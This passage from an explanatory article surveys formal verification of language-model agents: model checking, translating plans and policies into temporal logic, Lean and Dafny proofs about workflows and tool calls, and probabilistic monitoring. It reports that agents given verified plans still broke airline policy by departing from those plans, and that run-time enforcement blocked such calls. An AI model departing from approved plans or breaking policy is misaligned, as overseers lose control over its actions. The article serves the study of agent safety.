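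One task is to cross a frozen lake, a four-by-four grid with four holes. The agent picks a direction but moves that way only a third of the time, and otherwise slips sideways. Four of the five language models fell into a hole with probability 0.96 or more, compared with 0.18 for a small network trained specifically on the task. The fifth, Mistral 7B, never fell in, but its graph had only four states, too few to reach the goal six moves from the start. This is consistent with a model that answers "up" in every square and slides along the top row forever.

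These results are about the network's choices, but only for one model with one prompt wording and fixed random seeds. Checking was also slow, even for small tasks. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it took over four hours for the lake's 17 states and exceeded the five-hour limit on a toy stock market. A more capable model might cross the lake safely, but the tool would still have to query it in every state.

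Memory is a bigger obstacle. Gross and colleagues require the choice to depend only on the current state, but a typical agent's prompt includes its history. Since the history grows with every step, the agent never returns to exactly the same state. The history can't safely be ignored, as a BDI interpreter's cycle counter can, because it is part of the network's input and may affect the network's output.

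### Leaving the choice open

Most researchers verify what surrounds the neural network rather than the network itself. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce the safety of plans made by these agents. One system it describes, AgentVerify, treats the language model as a component that may choose anything. If a property holds on every run of the resulting formal model, it holds for the real agent whatever the network does, provided the formal model describes the surrounding software correctly.

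Suppose the cleaning robot's software offers the network only those actions whose preconditions are true. A checker can then prove that the robot never vacuums with a flat battery, but not that both rooms eventually become clean, because the network might choose moveR and moveL forever. Installing a better network would not change either result. The method can therefore rule out bad events, but it can establish little about whether the agent will finish its work.

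Dantas and colleagues report that AgentProof, a tool that extracts a graph from an agent's workflow, found structural defects in 27% of 18 workflows and violations of a human-approval policy in 55%. The check takes under a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. But somebody has to specify the graph in advance, and many agents decide on their next step only after seeing the result of the last one.

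### From a written plan to a state graph

Some agents write a plan before they act, which a model checker can check. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested this on PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems written in English. A language model read each problem and its proposed plan, then wrote a state graph for the model checker NuSMV and an LTL formula for the goal. NuSMV determined whether the plan was valid.

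For the cleaning agent, the plan might be "vacuum room 1, go to room 2, charge, vacuum room 2". The translation would have variables for the robot's location, the battery and each room, and another variable, stage, that moves through the four actions in order. The formula would be F(clean1 ∧ clean2). If the translation omitted the rule that suction needs a charged battery, the plan would pass even without its charging step.

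| Method | Unusable output | Correct verdicts among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o translates, NuSMV checks | 34.61% | 52.06% |
| GPT-4o judges the plan directly | none | 80.37% |
| GPT-5 translates, NuSMV checks | 6.87% | 95.89% |
| GPT-5 judges the plan directly | none | 99.59% |

Both models did better when they classified the plan directly as valid or invalid than when they were paired with a model checker. GPT-5 with NuSMV was correct about 89% of the time, counting unusable output as failure. Model checking does add a model and a formula that a person can inspect, and a verdict that follows from them.

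The table measures only verdicts, and a faulty translation can still lead to the right verdict. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's models passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intent, but they do not say how many. A pass therefore shows only that the translated plan reaches the translated goal, not that the translation is faithful or that the network will follow the plan.

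These plans are also easy to check. Each is a fixed sequence of actions, so NuSMV has to follow only one run and state explosion hardly arises. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and no study they included showed model checking on realistic tasks with hundreds of actions.

### How often is the translation wrong?

A small mistake in a formula can make a check worthless. For example, the rule "whenever the battery is flat, the robot eventually charges" is written G(¬battery → F charge). Without the G, the formula requires charging only if the battery is flat in the first state. The cleaning agent starts with a charged battery, so every plan would satisfy the shorter formula, including one that never charges.

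The best way to measure such errors is to test whether the translated formula is logically equivalent to a correct one. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, did this for English instructions and LTL:

| Instructions | Number | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errands for a robot | 678 | 91.0% | 88.5% |
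| Sentences with nested temporal conditions | 1,992 | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 599 | 97.2% | 96.2% |

Schön and colleagues ran each of these models once, and they ran GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting, but the pattern is clear. Simple commands rarely go wrong, while about a quarter of the nested conditions do. A nested condition might require, for example, that whenever the robot is at one place, it stay out of a second until it reaches a third.

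Older figures are much worse. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark for PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, on which 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were valid PDDL but only 24.8% were correct. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o failed mainly by using proposition names that did not match the ones provided. Software can reject a name that was not provided, but it cannot detect a provided name used in the wrong place.

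Proof assistants have the same limitation. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had an AI agent translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% as well formed, but only 57.7% also passed a check of meaning by two language models. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the rejected translations were wrong. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns policy rules into a specification, then writes a checking program and a Lean proof that the program matches the specification. The proof does not show that the specification matches the policy.

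### Proofs about workflows

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to verify workflows in which each step is an English instruction to a language model. Another language model labels each step with preconditions and postconditions, and Lean checks that earlier steps establish what later steps need. One software-repair workflow failed because a step for verifying the fix needed evidence from an earlier step but had no access to the conversation containing it.

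The proof relies on an assumption called LLMExec, which says that if a step's preconditions are true, the model *can* produce a result that satisfies its postconditions. In the notation of dynamic logic, this is

pre → ⟨step⟩ post,

and not the stronger pre → [step] post. The theorem therefore shows that the steps fit together and that a successful run is possible. It does not show that every run succeeds, and the network's competence at each step is an assumption.

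Wang and colleagues generated many workflows and, for each of two benchmarks, picked three that passed verification and three that failed. They ran these with five language models on 50 hard software problems and 100 questions about AI papers.

| Tasks | Solved with workflows that passed | Solved with workflows that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Software problems | 58.27% | 43.47% |
| Questions about papers | 36.60% | 27.53% |

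The differences suggest that the check detects flaws that matter in practice, but each benchmark had only six workflows, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Verified workflows still failed on over 40% of the software problems, which is consistent with the theorem.

This study also checked the accuracy of its translation step. The researchers reviewed all 1,460 labels in the 12 workflows and found 36 errors (2.47%), most of them conditions that were too permissive. Correcting the errors changed none of the verdicts.

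### Proofs about tool calls

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for proving that a plan obeys a company's policy before the agent calls any tool. The language model writes the plan as a graph whose transitions are tool calls, with conditions that determine which branch to take. Under one airline rule, any call that cancels a reservation must come after a call that checks the same reservation and confirms that none of its flights has been flown. The automated verifier Dafny tries to prove that every path through the plan satisfies all such rules and that the plan cannot get stuck.

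Proof suits this task because the plan branches on data. A rule might allow cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, and Dafny can cover every possible number of hours at once. The result depends on the tools behaving as their specifications say.

Dividing the work made the proofs easier. When the model could build its plans from verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds, 65 of 68 plans passed within the allowed attempts, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write each plan as a single piece.

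But a proof about the plan does not bind the network that carries it out. He and colleagues counted policy violations over 50 airline tasks:

| Plan given to the agent | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Not verified | 13 | 27 |
| Verified where possible | 10 | 24 |
| Verified where possible, with sub-plans | 12 | 22 |

Verification barely reduced the violations. Nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification when it had sub-plans, so most of its 12 remaining violations probably came from departing from the plan. Run-time enforcement, which blocks a forbidden tool call just before it happens, reduced both counts to zero.

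A language model drafted 24 formulas from the airline policy. The researchers checked them by hand but later still had to correct some rules and add missing ones. If each formula had a 97.2% chance of being right, the best rate in the LTL experiment, and errors were independent, all 24 would be right only about half the time.

### Models learned from behaviour

A researcher can also watch the agent and estimate how likely it is to behave in a particular way. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes how to learn a Markov chain, a state graph with a probability on each transition. The method records which facts relevant to the safety property are true at each moment of a run, treats each combination as a state, and counts how often one state follows another. A probabilistic model checker can then calculate, for example, the chance that a cleaning robot runs out of charge away from its socket.

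The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample runs, the estimated probability is within ε of the true one. This is much weaker than a proof that a failure never happens. If ε is 0.01, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs may be missing from the model, and an estimate of zero would still satisfy the guarantee.

Small values of ε require many observations. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 independent observations are enough to estimate a single probability to within ε = 0.01 with 95% confidence. Reducing ε to 0.001 multiplies that number by 100.

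The estimate also applies only to the conditions in which the researcher collected the runs, so a new version of the network or a different mix of tasks requires new data. Using a Markov chain also means assuming that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Two moments with the same battery level and the same clean rooms count as one state, even if in one of them a user has just told the agent to ignore its battery.
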